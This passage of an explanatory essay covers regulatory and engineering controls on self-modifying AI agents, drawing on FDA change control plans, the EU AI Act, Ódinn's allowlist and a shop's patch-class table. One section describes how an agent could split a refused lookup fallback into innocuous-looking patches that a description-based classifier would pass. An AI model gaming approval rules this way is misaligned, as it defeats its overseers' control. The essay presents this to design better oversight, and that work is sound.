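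FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for devices that use AI, recommends that a plan have three parts. The last column shows what the shop might write in its own plan.

| Part | Contents | The shop's version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes the manufacturer plans to make | Ignore differences in how customers type order numbers |
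| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and release each change | Replay, new cases, shadow run and canary, with pass marks set beforehand |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how to reduce the risks | Fewer failed lookups, and a risk of finding the wrong order, which the tool reduces by asking when two orders match |

FDA's December 2024 version had the same three parts, and its protocol covered data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. According to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of that version, the test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. A plan could cover changes that software makes automatically as well as those that a person reviews one by one. So FDA was willing to consider automatic promotion even for medical devices, provided it had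 examined the limits and tests first.

The first example in the appendix to the 2024 guidance is patient-monitoring software, and FDA's 2019 discussion paper on such plans worked through a similar case. The software analyses the heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen of patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the manufacturer can release a retrained version if it reduces false alarms without missing more real emergencies. But if the new version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer needs a new review to advertise this. The prediction may be a real improvement, but doctors would use the software differently, and the plan didn't cover that use.

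Minor changes fall outside a plan too. If a change wouldn't need a submission anyway, the manufacturer only has to document it under its ordinary quality rules. Companies still put such changes in their plans, Jessica Paulsen of FDA said, as reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The current guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which route a change should take (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

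FDA expects these plans to describe specific, planned modifications in detail. A manufacturer that retrains a model can do this because it knows roughly what it intends to change. The shop can't, because nobody knows what its agent will propose. The shop therefore has to define a class by what its changes may affect, which is harder to do precisely.

### Changes planned in advance under the EU AI Act

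Before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, the EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification*, defined in Article 3(23), requires a new assessment. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, a change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the system was assessed for.

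Article 43(4) also covers systems that continue to learn in service. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to such a system or its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This could plausibly include an agent that rewrites its own tools, although the wording fits a retrained model more naturally. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

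The Act is weaker than the American scheme in one respect. FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can use it, but for most of the uses in Annex III, including employment and education, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the assessment without an outside body. The company that would benefit from a generous plan therefore judges whether it is too generous, although authorities can still intervene later.

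Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each update. But an overseer can't judge an agent's answers well if she doesn't know that the agent has changed, so a provider that promotes changes automatically should at least tell her about them.

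The 2026 amendments changed the timetable but not Article 14 or Article 43(4). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14. Article 43 is in Section 5, but it concerns assessment against the postponed requirements, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

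For AI in products, the amendments also allow limits on some requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

Systems already on the market before the new dates have a grace period. According to EUR-Lex, if the design of such a system changes significantly after the relevant date, the provider must comply in full. A single edit by an agent could therefore bring the whole system under the Act. A company whose agent screens job applicants, for example, should have its gate check for significant design changes before promotion.

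### Allowlists and sorting rules

In software, the simplest form of advance approval is an allowlist, which permits only the actions listed on it. *Automatic improvements* describes the one in Ódinn, a program for running AI agents. Ódinn searches its log for repeated failures, uses a language model to assess them, and may then apply an adjustment from a fixed list. For example, if its model provider has failed several times, it may change how it retries requests. It saves the previous settings first so that the user can reverse the adjustment.

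This feature is on by default, unlike most of the self-improvement features described earlier. It can't grant permissions, disable safeguards, install skills or edit source code. The model can improve a proposal's title, explanation and priority, but ordinary code checks whether the action is on the list, so the model can't introduce a new kind of change by writing a persuasive explanation.

This limits Ódinn to remedies its developers thought of beforehand, so it could never have written lookup-16. The guide also doesn't mention testing whether an adjustment will help before it takes effect. Omitting that test may be acceptable for a small change to retries, but it wouldn't be for a change to code.

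Since the shop can't list every acceptable edit, it needs a rule that sorts patches by their effects:

- Can the shop undo or correct what the changed agent does?
- Does the patch need a new permission or use personal data in a new way?
- Who could a mistake affect, including people who never contacted the shop?

The size of a patch and the type of file it changes are poor substitutes for these questions. CERRE gives the example of an employer that uses the vendor's settings screen to adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off in its recruitment system. This changes no code or training data, but it may change the system's risks.

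A workable set of classes for the shop might look like this:

| Class | Changes included | Stages before promotion | Who permits promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tuning | A listed setting moves within a fixed range, such as one to three retries | Replay, including simulated outages | A program, under the signed rule |
| 2. Contained fix | One tool changes, exact checks are available, it needs no new permission or data, and the shop can correct mistakes | Replay, new cases, shadow run, and a canary with notice and an opt-out | A program, under the signed rule |
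| 3. Wide effect | A change to standing instructions, memory or refunds | The same stages, but with a canary of consenting customers | The approver, each time |
| 4. New power or exposure | A new permission, a new use of personal data, or possible harm that nobody can undo | The approver's agreement before any live test, then every stage in class 3 | The approver and whoever is responsible for personal data, each time |

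A patch belongs to the highest class that applies to any part of it. Lookup-15 is in class 4 because of its e-mail fallback, and lookup-16 is in class 2. No class covers changes to the tests, the logs, the gate or this table, because the agent has no authority to make them.

Under this rule, lookup-16 would have skipped the two-day wait for approval. It would still have clashed with the shop's new parcel labels and shown two customers the status of a stranger's parcel, as it did after the approver signed off on it.

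A limit on the tool's behaviour could have prevented the disclosure. Class 2 could require a lookup tool to answer only when exactly one order or parcel matches what the customer typed, with protected code enforcing this on every request. Once the new labels appeared, lookup-16 would have found two matches and asked the customer to check the number. A limit enforced in service can still work when conditions change in ways the patch's reviewer did not know about.

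### When the class is too wide

If the rule had instead allowed any "change that improves order lookup", it would have covered the e-mail fallback, and lookup-15 also met the statistical standard. Companies have an incentive to write rules this broad. CERRE describes the scope of the first conformity assessment as a strategic choice for the provider, because it determines who must reassess the system after later changes.

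Before she signs a class, the approver should ask what the most harmful patch that meets every condition would do. If she wouldn't accept that patch, the class is too wide. She can have a language model try to write such a patch. She can also apply the rule to patches she has already decided, and it should at least exclude lookup-15. To look for further mistakes in the rule, she could let the program classify new patches for three months while she continues to approve each one. At 30 patches a year, that would be only about eight patches. Even if she refused none that the rule would have promoted, the 95% upper bound on the rule's error rate would be about 31%, which is too high to prove that the rule is good.

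A narrow class makes more of the useful patches wait for a person, and it still can't rule out problems between systems. CERRE describes an imaginary hospital in which one system predicts the risk of surgery and another uses that prediction to decide how sensitive its ward alarms should be. The first system's maker updates it under an approved plan, and its predictions become more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system's makers tested it with the old predictions, so its performance may get worse even though nobody has changed it. So before the shop promotes a patch in class 2, it should test any other tool that reads the lookup's output.

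### When small changes add up

Each change can stay within a limit while the whole series goes far beyond what the approver intended. If class 1 let the agent lengthen the wait between retries by up to 20% at a time, ten changes could multiply the wait by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, turning a five-second wait into 31 seconds. The range in the table prevents this because it limits the setting itself, however many changes the agent makes.

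Code has no such simple measure of distance, so the shop has to use the same safeguard as against bio-creep and compare each new version with the last fully reviewed one. US device rules include a similar safeguard. Many manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under that plan, according to Innolitics' transcript. A chain of automatic updates therefore can't lower the standard for the next product.

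The shop could also end the standing approval after 20 promotions or six months, whichever comes first, and review the whole agent before renewing it. This requires a full review even when every change was good, and patches have to wait during the review.

### When the agent learns what passes

An agent's proposals can drift towards whatever the rule lets through without delay, much as they can towards whatever the tests reward, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

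Suppose the agent had written lookup-19, which stores a customer's recent orders, and later proposed that the lookup use a stored order whenever it finds no match. The second patch would change a few lines in one tool and need no new permission, and the agent could truthfully describe it as a fix for failed lookups. But together the two patches would recreate much of the fallback that the approver refused.

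A classifier that relied on patch descriptions would probably accept this one. The classifier should instead check which files, data and permissions the patch involves and what the patch does in tests. The rule that an order must match what the customer typed would block the patch however the agent described it. The shop should also keep the classifier's code and detailed results from the agent, although this makes it harder for the agent to correct honest mistakes.

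Some patches will still meet the letter of the rule and defeat its purpose, so a person needs to read promoted patches afterwards. A sample works well only when there are many of them. If three of the year's 30 patches are bad in this way and the approver reads six at random, the chance that she sees none of the three is

(24 × 23 × 22) / (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 50%.

At that volume she should read all 30. Customers still get each fix sooner, but her workload hardly falls, and she also has to write and maintain the rule. Advance approval saves much more time when there are many changes. Reading a random sample of 30 of the rules that passed the gate in the Self-Healing Harness experiment would take seven and a half hours, compared with 311 hours for reading them all. If one rule in ten were bad, the sample would include at least one bad rule about 96% of the time.

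### Who can withdraw the approval

If the approver finds a bad patch, the shop has to decide whether the rest of its class should keep its advance approval. *ADR-0009* (2026), a design record for a programming agent called codegenie, leaves this decision to people. The project gives each class of task a trust tier, which determines how much autonomy the agent has. After a failure, a program recalculates the evidence and may recommend a different tier, but only a person can raise or lower it.

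According to the record, a failure on Tuesday may not lead to a lower tier until Thursday, and the agent keeps working at the higher tier in the meantime. The project accepts this delay because lowering a tier also affects operators and customers, and it doesn't want software to make that decision alone.

It makes more sense for the shop to treat the two directions differently, as it does with promotion and rollback. Only the approver should be able to widen or restore a class, but a serious fault should suspend it automatically. At worst, a false alarm makes some good patches wait a couple of days for her to read them.
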